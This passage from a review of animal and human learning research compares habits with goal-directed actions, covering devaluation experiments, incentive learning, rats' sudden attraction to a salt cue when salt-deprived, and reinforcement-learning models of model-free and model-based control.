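Telling people that a button now loses them money also prompts them to think, which could suppress a habit that feeding them until they are full would not. So the drop in persistent pressing doesn't by itself show that the earlier pressing wasn't a habit. The team's reanalysis of data from the snack studies by Pool's and Gera's groups is more convincing. People in those studies were more likely to keep pressing if the meal had reduced their liking for the food less. If their pressing had been a habit, how much they still liked the food should have made no difference.

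Devaluation may be the wrong test for people. The main alternative, which experimenters also use with rats, is to make responding prevent the reward. *The Degraded Contingency Test Fails to Detect Habit Induction in Humans* reports three preregistered experiments that used this test. Participants trained for three days and practised one response four times as often as another, but the extra practice did not make that response more habitual.

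### Why people are hard to test

Unlike rats, people know they are in an experiment, and they will often work out that the researchers have fed them a bowl of crisps for a reason. Human experiments also rely on instructions, which describe the rules and invite people to reason about them. In the avoidance tasks, every participant could state which signal went with which response and which outcome. A person who knows this and has nothing else to do can easily override an urge to press.

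The training is also short compared with the practice behind everyday habits. De Wit's team cites a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, with a range of 18 to 254. Three days of button pressing may be too short to form much of a habit, even with many repetitions.

Habits formed outside the laboratory sometimes persist after the outcome loses value. In a field experiment that de Wit and colleagues describe, researchers gave people stale popcorn. People who said they had a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema tended to eat it anyway when they were in a cinema, but habit strength made no difference to how much people ate in a meeting room. This resembles the finding that rats' habits weakened in a new chamber. However, the researchers did not create the popcorn habit, so people with a strong habit may have differed from the others in some other way.

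Human experiments also tend to offer two responses for two different rewards, which often keeps rats goal-directed even after long training. In the snack task, only one button worked at a time, but the two kinds of block were mixed throughout, so rats might not have formed a habit under those conditions either.

### Giving people less time to think

If deliberation hides habits, making the task harder or faster should reveal them. Watson, Gladwin and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*. They wanted to fix a problem with the slips-of-action task, in which every outcome is worth points during training, so people can do well without paying attention to which outcome they are earning. If they never learned the outcomes, they can't adjust when one loses its value.

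In the new task, participants played a skateboarder collecting ice creams from passing vans and scooters. Each vehicle always carried the same one of four ice creams. Before each round, the screen showed which two ice creams would add a point and which two would subtract one. Participants had 600 milliseconds to press the space bar, before the ice cream came into view, so they had to remember what each vehicle carried.

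During training, vans and scooters appeared in separate rounds. Two of the ice creams were always valuable in van rounds, and the other two were always valuable in scooter rounds. The right response to each vehicle never changed, so a habit could form. In the test, vans and scooters appeared together and the valuable ice creams varied, so half of the vehicles now required the opposite response. The design is symmetrical because some outcomes lose value while others gain it. A person with a habit should press for a vehicle whose ice cream has become worthless and fail to press for one whose ice cream has become valuable.

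Participants made both kinds of error, although they could say almost perfectly what each vehicle carried. More practice made no difference to how often they made these errors. In the first experiment, 28 people saw some vehicles 32 times and others 96 times. In the second, 39 people trained over eight days and saw some vehicles 74 times and others 518 times. They rated their responses to the more practiced vehicles as more automatic, but were no worse at adjusting those responses. In the first experiment, people with better working memory made fewer errors, which suggests that the errors depended at least partly on how well people could keep the current goal in mind.

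Practice had a clear effect when researchers controlled the timing more precisely. In *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* (2019), Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues taught people to press a different key for each of four symbols. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days and the other for about 40, according to the summary in *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*. The researchers then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols, and everyone learned the new rule.

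Participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key exactly on the fourth. The researchers controlled how long people had to prepare by showing the symbol well before that tone or just before it. When time was short, the group with four days of practice pressed the old key more often than the other group. With more than 600 milliseconds to prepare, the groups did not differ. Hardwick's team concluded that people still prepared the old response every time but normally replaced it before they acted.

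Other laboratories have also found that old responses return when time is short. But no outcome loses its value in this experiment. The rule changes, so people have to choose a different key, whereas after devaluation they have to hold back from pressing at all. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) compared the two situations after identical training. Participants completed 1,440 trials over six days, guiding a character called Sam who liked meeting people and being in nature. For 29 of them, Sam then grew bored of one of these outcomes. For another 28, the experimenters reversed the correct responses to some of the pictures. Both groups had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response. The two tests gave different results, so researchers can't assume that a habit revealed by swapping keys would also survive devaluation.

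Rafei and colleagues also describe an experiment by Du and Haith that comes closer to showing an overtraining effect in humans. Under time pressure, people found it harder to withhold a response if they had practised the association extensively outside the laboratory, such as A going with 1 and B with 2. A day of training did not have this effect.

### Planning and the two-step task

A person who keeps pressing after devaluation might have a strong habit or might be planning poorly, and the test can't distinguish the two possibilities. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) addressed this problem by measuring how people learned an action before devaluing what it earned. They used the two-step task, a game designed to separate model-based planning from model-free learning.

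In each round, the player chooses between two pictures, left and right. The choice leads to either a red box or a blue box, which may contain a coin. Left leads to the red box 70% of the time and to the blue box 30% of the time. For right, the odds are reversed. Each box's chance of containing a coin drifts slowly during the game, so the player has to keep learning which box is better.

Suppose a player chooses left, which rarely leads to the blue box, but lands there this time and finds a coin. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose left again because that choice was rewarded. A model-based planner raises its estimate of the blue box's value and uses its knowledge that right usually leads there, so it becomes more likely to choose right.

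| After choosing left, the player gets | Model-free learner leans towards | Model-based planner leans towards |
|---|---|---|
| the red box (usual) and a coin | left | left |
| the red box (usual) and no coin | right | right |
| the blue box (unusual) and a coin | left | right |
| the blue box (unusual) and no coin | right | left |

The researchers can estimate how much a player uses each method from how often they repeat a choice. Let *R* be +1 after a coin and −1 after no coin, and let *T* be +1 after the usual route and −1 after the unusual one. The equation is

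log-odds of repeating the choice = *b*₀ + *b*₁*R* + *b*₂*T* + *b*₃*RT*

A model-free learner repeats whatever was rewarded, so *b*₁ measures model-free learning. The product *RT* is +1 in exactly the two rows of the table where a planner would choose left again, so *b*₃ measures planning.

In the first experiment, 90 people played one such game for gold coins and another for silver, paying one cent for each choice. After 200 rounds, they learned that their container for one colour was full, so further coins of that colour were worth nothing. The game then continued with the results hidden, as in an extinction test. Someone acting on the coins' current value would stop paying to play for the worthless colour.

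People who had planned more during the game were better at stopping. *b*₃ was 0.08 for a person of average sensitivity to devaluation, about 0.18 for someone one standard deviation more sensitive, and about zero for someone one standard deviation less sensitive. The amount of model-free learning, *b*₁, was not detectably related to devaluation sensitivity.

The colour of the screen's border told players which coin was at stake, so they could have stopped playing for the worthless coin without using anything they had learned about the pictures. A second experiment with 95 people removed this shortcut and had the same result. Each box held its own colour of coin, so players had to use what they had learned about the routes to avoid the worthless coin.

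The paper's title goes a little further than its evidence. The experiments compared people who already differed in how much they planned, but did not change how much anyone planned. They also did not vary the amount of training, so they don't show how habits grow with practice. But they do suggest that failing a devaluation test reflects a person's planning more than the strength of their model-free learning. This affects how to interpret research on obsessive-compulsive disorder, where patients often keep responding for devalued outcomes. De Wit and colleagues argue that these patients may have ordinary habits but a weaker ability to override them.

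### Hidden habits or a weak effect?

One reading of this research is that practice builds habits in people much as it does in rats, and deliberate control usually hides them. Hardwick's experiment is the best evidence for this, because the old responses returned only when people had too little time to replace them. The other reading is that the human overtraining effect is weaker than textbooks suggest, or that the 2009 result was a fluke. Repeated failures to reproduce that result with the snack task, in samples up to ten times as large as the original, support this second reading.

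The idea of hidden habits is hard to refute if deliberate control can explain every failure to find a habit. But it does predict that practice will make devaluation less effective when people are rushed. Watson's team rushed people and found no such effect, even with seven times as much practice. Their limit of 600 milliseconds may have been slightly too long, since the effect of practice disappeared at about that time in Hardwick's experiment. Du and Haith's result fits the prediction, but it involved associations people had known since childhood.

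Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) object to treating behaviour as either completely goal-directed or completely habitual, and the human evidence supports their objection. People seem to retain practised responses that they can make unintentionally when they are hurried or in a familiar place. However, the claim that a few days of extra training will make people keep working for something they no longer want rests mainly on one study of 32 people, and larger studies since then are strong evidence against it.

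## Must an animal experience the changed reward before acting on it?

A rat may keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wants out of habit, or because it knows that pressing brings food but does not know that the food has lost its value. In many experiments, rats learned of the change in value only by eating or drinking the outcome again. Psychologists call this incentive learning, which is learning through direct contact how good an outcome is in a given bodily state.

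In 1992 Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and tested them when they were full. Being full made no difference to their pressing unless they had already eaten that food when they weren't hungry. Rats that had learned to press when well fed likewise needed to have eaten the food when hungry. Without that experience, they pressed slowly when hungry, as if they did not realise how good the food would now be. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, replicated the finding that a drop in hunger has no detectable effect on pressing if rats haven't eaten the food in the less hungry state.

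This is compatible with the satiety experiments described earlier, in which an hour of free access to a food made rats press less for it. Those rats kept eating the food as their hunger faded, so they learned what it was like when they were full. Balleine's rats had that chance only if the experimenter gave it to them.

Dickinson and Balleine described a devaluation experiment with two rewards in a 2002 review, which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes summarises in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*. Hungry rats learned that pressing a lever brought sugar water and pulling a chain brought food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. The rats used the lever and the chain equally, even though a thirsty rat should prefer the lever.

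Before training, other rats had extra sessions in which sugar water and pellets arrived from time to time with no lever or chain in the chamber. Rats that were thirsty in these sessions later pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain, but rats that were hungry in them did not.

The rats drank sugar water when thirsty before they had ever seen the lever, so those sessions can't have strengthened a habit of pressing it. They must have combined that experience with their later discovery that the lever produced sugar water. Their pressing was therefore goal-directed, yet thirst had no effect on pressing in rats without that experience.

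In 1996 Shipley and Colwill failed to reproduce this result. Their thirsty rats favoured the action that had earned sugar water, even though they had never drunk it when thirsty. Dickinson and Balleine noticed that the solution was more dilute than theirs, repeated the experiment with dilute sugar water, and also found that rats adjusted at once. They suggested that weak sugar water tastes much like plain water, which the rats had drunk when thirsty all their lives. This is plausible, though they proposed it only after seeing the result. It also shows how hard it is to be sure that a rat has had no relevant experience.

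Edward Tolman had puzzled over similar behaviour in the 1940s and 1950s. Rats that had learned a maze when thirsty kept running to the water when they were hungry, and ignored the place where they could find food (Dayan and Berridge, 2014, *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*). They switched once they had eaten the food while hungry. Tolman thought people, too, sometimes feel drawn to something that doesn't match what their body needs.

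### Illness without another taste

In most experiments with lithium chloride, the rat eats the food and becomes ill several times. From the second pairing on, it also tastes a food that has already made it sick. In 1991 Balleine and Dickinson tested whether the illness would be enough to change the rat's behavior without this further taste.

Experimenters trained thirsty rats to press a lever for sucrose solution in a single session. Some rats received lithium chloride, which made them ill, immediately afterwards. Others received it after a delay too long for them to connect the illness with the sucrose. Before the extinction test, the experimenters gave some rats in each group another taste of sucrose and the others only water. Balleine and colleagues explain that only rats that had both become ill immediately after training and tasted the sucrose again pressed less.

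If the illness had taught the rats that sucrose leads to sickness, they should have pressed less even without tasting it again. Balleine and Dickinson concluded that devaluation by illness takes two steps. The illness first creates a link between the taste and nausea, which the rat doesn't yet know about. When the rat next tastes the sucrose, it then feels disgust and learns that the sucrose is now unpleasant.

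Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning, Dickinson felt thirsty and set out to find more watermelon, with no sense that anything had changed. The nausea began only when the watermelons came into view near the stalls, and Dickinson gagged at the first mouthful. Knowing about the wine did not help, because the aversion was to the watermelon.

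These findings make a devaluation test harder to interpret. A rat that keeps pressing may have a habit, or it may be pursuing a goal whose new value it hasn't yet discovered. Letting the rat taste the food again, away from the lever, can help distinguish the two. This should reduce pressing if the rat is goal-directed, whereas overtrained rats keep pressing even after tasting the devalued food.

### The lever and the food flap

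Balleine's 1992 experiment accidentally included a second test. After pressing the lever, a rat had to walk to the food tray and push open a flap to get the food. Opening the flap was also an action that led to food, but a change in hunger affected it differently from lever pressing. The table shows what rats did when Balleine tested them in a hunger state in which they had never eaten the food.

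| State during training | State during the test | Lever | Flap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Full | pressed often | did not open it |
| Well fed | Hungry | pressed slowly | opened it often |

A full rat therefore pressed the lever for food but, in the same session, left the food uncollected behind the flap. Illness had the same effect in Balleine and Dickinson's experiments with sucrose. Rats opened the flap less after sucrose had been paired with illness once, whether or not they had tasted the sucrose since.

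The flap may have smelled of food, or rats may treat pushing a flap differently from pressing a lever. To rule out these explanations, Balleine and three colleagues trained rats in 1995 to perform two actions in sequence, such as pressing a lever and then pulling a chain, with no flap over the tray. When the rats were full, they immediately performed the second action less, but they performed the first action less only if they had already eaten the pellets while full. In chambers without a flap, where pressing the lever was the last step before the food, pressing also adjusted immediately.

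Balleine and colleagues repeated the two-action experiment using illness. Sixteen thirsty rats learned the sequence for water over 15 sessions, then earned sucrose in a single session. Half received lithium chloride immediately afterward and half six hours later. In the next day's extinction test, the rats given it immediately performed the final action less than the others, but the opening action just as much.

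In a second experiment, all 16 rats received lithium chloride immediately. The next day, half drank some sucrose in the chamber, with the lever and chain removed, and half drank water.

| After the illness, the rat drank | Opening action | Final action |
|---|---|---|
| water | still frequent | infrequent |
| sucrose | infrequent | infrequent |

When the rats could later earn sucrose again, both groups reduced both actions to a similar extent. Their aversions were therefore equally strong, and the extra drink had earlier affected only whether the aversion influenced the first action. Each experiment had only eight rats per group, but the pattern was the same for hunger and illness, and for flaps, levers and chains.

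It also helps explain a result that seemed to contradict the need for incentive learning. In experiments published in 1992 and 1994, Robert Rescorla paired one of two foods with illness once and did not let the rats taste it again. They still cut back on the action that had earned that food. Rescorla's chambers had no flap, so each action was the last one before the food.

### A disgusting cue becomes attractive

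The flap shows that some behaviour can adjust without new experience of the outcome. Robinson and Berridge (2013) reported a more dramatic example in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, using a Pavlovian cue, which signals that an outcome is coming whatever the animal does.

The outcome was a salt solution three times as salty as seawater. Rats won't normally drink this, so the researchers squirted it into the mouths of 12 rats through implanted tubes. Before each squirt, a metal lever slid out of the wall and a sound played for eight seconds. The salt arrived as the lever withdrew. A different lever and sound on the opposite side of the chamber signalled a squirt of sugar solution, and a third lever signalled nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect.

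The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings of each cue with its outcome, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of a severe salt shortage. The next day, they presented the levers again without salt or sugar.

The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared. They sniffed, grasped and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. They treated the sugar lever much as before and continued to ignore the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more excited by metal objects. More than 80% of the rats also licked their lips or paws while the salt lever was out, as they would for a pleasant taste.

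The rats had not yet tasted the salt solution while short of salt. When the researchers gave it to them later that day, they showed about 40 times as many signs of enjoyment as on any earlier day. But tasting it did not make the lever any more attractive than it already was. Five days later, when the rats had recovered their salt balance, they were again much less drawn to the lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution since.

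The rats had had only bad experiences with the salt lever, so a rat that had stored only an estimate of how good or bad the lever was should have kept avoiding it. Evidently the rats had also learned that the lever meant salt. They somehow combined that knowledge with a bodily state that was new to them and treated the lever as attractive.

Salt deprivation may not have been completely new to the rats. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, note that laboratory animals almost never run short of salt, because their diet contains plenty. But Byrnes suggests that the rats may have been slightly short of it now and then, and their food must have tasted a little salty. They could have learned from this that salt is good when they need it, much as Shipley and Colwill's rats may have learned about weak sugar water from drinking plain water.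 However, they would have had to generalize a long way, from mildly salty food to a solution that had disgusted them dozens of times.

### Earlier experiments with salt

In 1968 Krieckhaus and Wolf reported that rats short of salt pressed more on a lever that had earlier produced salty water, although they had not needed salt during training. In a 1978 study by Fudim, rats that needed salt drank more of an almond or banana solution if they had previously tasted that flavour with salt.

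These results look like goal-directed behaviour, in which a rat needs salt, remembers that the lever produces it, and presses. Dickinson and Nicholas tested this interpretation in 1983. In Byrnes's simplified description of the experiment, rats could drink salty water behind one door and plain water behind another. Pressing a lever opened the salty-water door for one group and the plain-water door for the other. In each group, the remaining door opened by itself, and both doors opened equally often.

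The researchers then made the rats crave salt, sealed the doors and disconnected the lever. Both groups pressed equally often, although pressing had produced salty water for only one of them. The craving made them press more, and the increase was larger if they had tasted more salty water during training. So the craving made the rats more active in a place where they had found salt, but they weren't using their knowledge of what the lever did.

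It matters whether an animal changes the right action, because if the experiment had included only rats that pressed for salty water, their increased pressing would have looked like evidence that they immediately understood salt's new value. Robinson and Berridge accept that rats have often failed to work for salt when they first needed it, but have succeeded after tasting it in that state. Salt being a special kind of reward therefore can't fully explain the contrast with the Dead Sea experiment.

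### Why would cues change before actions do?

Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational control of goal directed action*, explain the contrast with two processes. The Pavlovian process responds to signals associated with an outcome. Bodily needs affect it directly, so a signal for salt becomes exciting when the animal needs salt, without further experience. The instrumental process uses knowledge of what an action produces and a learned value for that outcome. Hunger and thirst don't change this value directly, so the animal has to eat or drink the outcome while hungry or thirsty to learn its value in that state.

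On this account, a rat at the flap is close to sights and sounds that have always come just before food, so the Pavlovian process strongly affects what it does. A rat at the lever is further from the food, and its behavior depends more on the food's learned value. Dickinson and Nicholas's rats pressed more because the whole chamber had become a signal for salt.

Two later studies support the separation. In 2003 Corbit and Balleine played a food signal to rats performing a sequence of two actions. The signal increased only the second action, whereas tasting the food in a new state changed only the first. In 2001 Corbit, Muir and Balleine damaged different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. Damage to its outer shell stopped food signals from boosting the rats' actions but left the effect of devaluation intact. Damage to its core removed the effect of devaluation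 but left the boost from food signals intact.

Balleine and colleagues also consider an explanation that needs only one process. The final action may become linked to the most noticeable features of the outcome, such as a strong sweet taste, and the first action to vaguer ones. Illness would mainly spoil the noticeable features. When the rat tasted the sucrose again, it would experience both kinds of features together, and its dislike could spread from the noticeable features to the vaguer ones. This explanation fits the results of the two-action experiments, but it doesn't as easily explain why damage to two parts of one brain region has opposite effects.

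Dayan and Berridge also distinguish cues from actions. Many computational accounts had treated Pavlovian learning as model-free, meaning that a cue carries only a stored value. Dayan and Berridge argue that the Dead Sea result rules this out. The salt lever became attractive and the other levers did not change, so the rats must have known which outcome each lever signalled. They call this a model-based form of Pavlovian learning.

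Ordinary planning doesn't fully explain the result either. A planner can predict that salt is coming, but it must also judge how good the salt will be, and these rats had only bad memories of the salt solution. Dayan and Berridge discuss an old idea of Pavlov's that might help explain the result, that a cue may partly activate the same sensory areas of the brain as the outcome itself. If the lever made a rat's brain respond a little as it would to the taste of salt, the rat's current bodily state could make that response pleasant before any salt arrived, which would fit the lip-licking.

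Animals may not need the sophisticated parts of the brain to respond to a changed reward. Dayan and Berridge cite a 1982 study by Wirsig and Grill in which rats still responded appropriately to a new need for salt after surgeons had removed their neocortex, the brain's outer layer. An ability this important for survival may be largely innate.

Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan suggested an explanation in 2005 for why a rat needs to taste the outcome again before its lever pressing changes. The rat's planning system may already have an estimate of the new value, but that estimate is uncertain because the bodily state is unfamiliar. The habit system's estimate doesn't reflect the change, so its uncertainty stays low and the habit system controls the action. Tasting the outcome removes the uncertainty in the planning system's estimate. Responses to cues might adjust sooner because predicting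 an outcome from a cue doesn't involve uncertainty about whether the animal's own action will produce it.

Byrnes proposes that expectations of a bodily event, such as tasting salt, reach back only a few seconds or steps before the event, while the learned value of a plan reaches back much further. The salt lever came immediately before the salt, but a rat pressing for food still had to walk to the tray and open the flap.

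Evidence from cues alone suggests that distance from the reward matters. Holland and Rescorla found in 1975 that after a food was devalued, rats' responses quickly weakened to a signal that came directly before it, but weakened less to a second signal that the rats knew only through the first. The rats had no action to evaluate in these experiments, so the difference between cues and actions can't be the whole explanation.

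### A formula for the effect of bodily state

Zhang and colleagues had already proposed a formula for how a change in the body alters the pull of a cue. For pleasant outcomes it is

current value = κ*r* + γ*V*

Here *r* is the learned value of the outcome that the cue signals, and *V* is the learned value of whatever follows. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives less weight to later events. The number κ (kappa) represents the animal's bodily state. If that state is the same as during learning, κ is 1 and the learned value does not change. For a food cue, hunger raises κ and being full lowers it.

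Multiplication doesn't work for the salt lever. If its learned value is −2 and the craving raises κ to 10, the result is −20, which means the rat should avoid the lever even more. For unpleasant outcomes, Zhang and colleagues therefore added the logarithm of κ:

current value = *r* + log κ + γ*V*

With the same numbers and nothing following the salt, the value is −2 + 2.3 = 0.3, so the lever becomes slightly attractive. When κ is 1, its logarithm is zero and the value stays at −2.

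Using one formula for pleasant outcomes and another for unpleasant ones is awkward. Smith and Read (2018), in *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models*, show that multiplication is enough if an outcome has several features, each with its own bodily need. A very salty drink supplies salt, which is good for a rat that lacks it, but risks giving the rat too much. In their example, a moderately salty drink scores 0.5 for supplying salt and 0 for the risk, while the very salty drink scores 1 and −1. The weight on the risk is always 2, while the weight on supplying salt depends on how much the rat needs it.

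| Rat's condition | Weight on supplying salt | Moderately salty drink | Very salty drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much salt | −1 | −0.5 | −3 |
| Short of salt | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Very short of salt | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |

A rat that is very short of salt wants both drinks but still prefers the milder one, which matches what researchers observed. Smith and Read chose the numbers to illustrate the idea rather than measuring them in rats.

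Dayan and Berridge acknowledge that the kappa formula describes the change in value without explaining how the brain produces it. Before applying the right κ, the brain has to know which lever signals salt and which signals sugar. A single stored value for each lever doesn't contain that information.

The information involved might be quite simple, however. *Reward Bases*, a model published in 2024, stores a separate value for each type of reward and weights these values according to the animal's current needs. A cue's total value can then change as soon as those needs do, without the animal predicting a sequence of events. The model reproduces how dopamine cells respond in rats that have filled up on one of two foods. Dopamine, a chemical messenger, is important for motivation and for learning from reward.

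### Cues can promote work for an unwanted outcome

A cue's effects on behaviour don't always change when the outcome does. In Pavlovian-instrumental transfer, a cue that signals a food can make an animal work harder for that food, even if the animal learned about the cue and the action separately. In a 2004 study by Peter Holland, a cue for a food that rats had learned to dislike still made them perform the action that had earned it, but it no longer sent them to the food dish as often. This resembles the result with the lever and the flap, since the behaviour closest to eating changed and the earlier action did not.

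In *Evidence of a goal-directed process in human Pavlovian-instrumental transfer*, Seabrooke, Le Pelley and colleagues (2017) found a similar effect in people. Participants learned to press one key for crisps and another for popcorn. The researchers then coated one of the foods in ground cloves and olive oil, let the participants taste it, and told them they would have to eat everything they earned. The 50 participants in the analysis mostly chose the food that still tasted good. A picture of that food increased their choice of it by about 19 percentage points, compared with a grey rectangle. A picture of the spoiled food increased their choice of it by about 13 points, and the two increases did not differ significantly.

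The participants may still have been thinking about what they wanted. In a later experiment, when the cues signalled that both foods were equally likely, people's choices did depend on which food was spoiled. Seabrooke's team concluded that people consider both how likely each food is and how much they want it, and that these influence choice separately. If so, a picture of popcorn might lead someone to press for popcorn because it seems more available, even if they don't like it.

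The effect also depends on how soon people will have to consume the outcome. In *Cue-elicited food seeking is eliminated with aversive outcomes following outcome devaluation* (2015), Eder and Dignath gave people two lemonades and added a bad-tasting chemical to one. Cues for the bad-tasting drink no longer made people work for it if they had to drink what they earned right after each block of the test, but the cues still had this effect if people did not have to drink it right away.

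Dayan and Berridge suggest that an animal's idea of an outcome can become less detailed with long training, a process they call defocusing. A cue or action that once brought watermelon to mind might later bring to mind only something juicy and pleasant. Feeling sick after eating watermelon would not make that vaguer idea less appealing. Christopher Adams similarly suspected that rats trained for longer had forgotten exactly what they were working for.

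### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Researchers could repeat the Dead Sea experiment with a few seconds, or another signal, between the lever and the salt. This would help test whether the important difference is between cues and actions or between events near to and far from the outcome. If the lever stayed repellent until the rats had tasted salt in their new state, distance from the outcome would explain much of the contrast between cues and actions. If the lever became attractive before then, the result would favour Dickinson and Balleine's view that bodily needs act directly on cues.

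According to Daw, Niv and Dayan's explanation, rats need to taste the reward again because a habit system with more certain estimates overrides a less certain planning system. If so, rats with too little practice to form a strong habit should need the taste less. Balleine and Dickinson's rats needed it after only one session of working for sucrose, which counts somewhat against the explanation. But the planning system's estimates would also have been less certain after so little training, so a proper test would have to vary the amount of training while keeping the change in bodily state the same.

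Dayan and Berridge report that rats given a drug that blocks dopamine receptors can still learn an outcome's new value by tasting it, but cues motivate them less. Their evidence includes *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, by Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues. This difference supports the idea that cues and goals use separate mechanisms. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) found that feeding rats until they were full quickly reduced the dopamine released in response to a food cue, without any further pairing of the cue with the food.

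Salt may be an exception, since *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not affect rats' appetite for salt. In Robinson and Berridge's experiment, this region became much more active when rats that craved salt saw the salt lever, but activity alone doesn't show that dopamine there made the lever attractive. Blocking the same receptors just before the rats first encounter the lever while craving salt would test this directly.

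Dayan and Berridge propose disrupting the connections from the prefrontal cortex to the midbrain cells that release dopamine. If planning and cue-driven motivation use the same knowledge of outcomes, and that knowledge reaches the dopamine cells through these connections, a salt-starved rat should no longer be drawn to the lever. If the rat still approached it, the change in the lever's appeal would probably depend on deeper parts of the brain, as results from rats without a neocortex suggest.

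## How do learning algorithms explain habits and goal-directed actions?

In reinforcement learning, goal-directed actions come from planning, while habits are usually explained by the animal's reliance on values it stored earlier. Each explanation has its own equation, so we can calculate what an agent should do when a reward changes. Suppose an agent can press a lever for a pellet with a reward of 1 or pull a chain for a drink with a reward of 0.5. It learns to prefer the lever, and then the pellet becomes disgusting.

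### Two ways to calculate the value of an action

A model-free learner stores a number *Q*(*s*, *a*), its estimate of how good it is to take action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it works out how wrong the estimate was and corrects part of the error:

δ = γ[*R*(*s*′) + max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)] − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + ηδ

Here *s*′ is the situation the action led to, and *R*(*s*′) is the reward the agent received there. The agent may earn more later, so it adds max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), the highest value it has stored for any action *a*′ available in *s*′. The discount factor γ (gamma) makes later rewards count for less. The prediction error δ (delta) is positive if the result was better than the old estimate and negative if it was worse. The learning rate η (eta) is the fraction of the error that the agent corrects each time. Computer scientists call this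 temporal-difference learning because it compares estimates made at successive moments.

A planner works out the value when it has to choose:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × γ[*R̂*(*s*′) + max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

*T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the planner's estimate of the probability that action *a* in situation *s* leads to *s*′. Σ means that the planner does the calculation for every situation that might follow and adds up the results. *R̂*(*s*′) is its estimate of the reward in *s*′, and the hat shows that the planner had to learn this too. To find max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), the planner applies the same equation again, one step further into the future, whereas the model-free learner would look up a stored number.

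*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) gives both equations with discounting that starts one step later. The version here also discounts for the wait between an action and its reward, which changes the numbers slightly but not the argument.

### The lever and the chain

In this example, the discount factor is 0.9, each action always produces its outcome, and nothing else happens until the next trial. During training, the model-free learner's prediction errors shrink to zero as its stored values approach 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for pressing the lever and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for pulling the chain. The planner calculates the same two values, so both agents prefer the lever.

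The experimenter now devalues the pellet to −1 while the lever is out of reach. Assume for now that the planner's estimate *R̂* changes to match. When the lever returns, the planner calculates 0.9 × −1 = −0.9 for pressing and 0.45 for the chain, so it immediately switches to the chain. The model-free learner updates the value of pressing only after a press, and it hasn't pressed since the devaluation. It still has 0.9 stored for the lever, so it presses.

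If pressing still produces pellets, the first bad pellet gives a prediction error of −0.9 − 0.9 = −1.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the stored value falls by 0.18.

| Presses since devaluation | Stored value if presses produce the bad pellet | Stored value if presses produce nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.66 |

After three bad pellets, the model-free learner's value for pressing drops below the chain's value of 0.45, and it switches to the chain. In an extinction test, however, the learner receives no pellets, so its stored value for pressing falls only because pressing produces nothing. That value falls just as fast in a control agent whose pellets are still good. An experimenter comparing the two agents would therefore find no effect of devaluation, which is the experimental sign of a habit.

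Animals don't always choose the option with the higher value, so modellers usually make the choice partly random. A common rule makes the probability of each action proportional to *e*^(β*Q*), where a larger β (beta) means a stronger preference for the better option. If β is 5, the model-free learner presses on about 90% of trials before devaluation and at the same rate when the lever returns. After three bad pellets, its rate falls to about 45%. The planner presses on about 0.1% of trials as soon as the lever returns.

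Relearning takes longer for actions further from the food. Suppose the agent has to press the lever and then open a flap. Opening the flap has a stored value of 0.9, and pressing, one step earlier, has 0.81. The first bad pellet lowers the value of opening the flap to 0.72 but leaves pressing at 0.81, because the agent updated that value before it reached the food. After three bad pellets, opening the flap has fallen to 0.41 and pressing only to 0.76.

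### Which system should take control?

Rats seem to have both systems, so something must determine which one they follow when the two disagree. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain uses the estimate from whichever system is more certain. In their model, each system assigns probabilities to a range of possible values for an action, and the variance of this distribution measures the system's uncertainty. If the stored value of pressing is 0.9 with a variance of 0.01, and the planner's value is −0.9 with a variance of 0.02, the agent follows the stored value and presses the lever. If the variances are swapped, it doesn't press.

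Uncertainty here means not knowing the true value, which is different from the reward being a matter of chance. An agent that knows a lever delivers a reward half the time is not uncertain about the lever's value, even though it can't predict whether the next press will be rewarded.

Early in training, the planner is more certain than the model-free learner because it makes better use of limited experience. Once it discovers food in the tray, it can immediately work out the value of every action that leads there. A model-free learner has to update values backward one step at a time, as in the example with the flap. But planning also introduces errors because no planner can follow every possible sequence of events. Daw and colleagues represent these errors as noise that builds up with each step of the search and does not decrease with practice. Looking up a stored value adds hardly any noise.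 Both systems also assume that the world may change, so they gradually discount old experience and never become completely certain.

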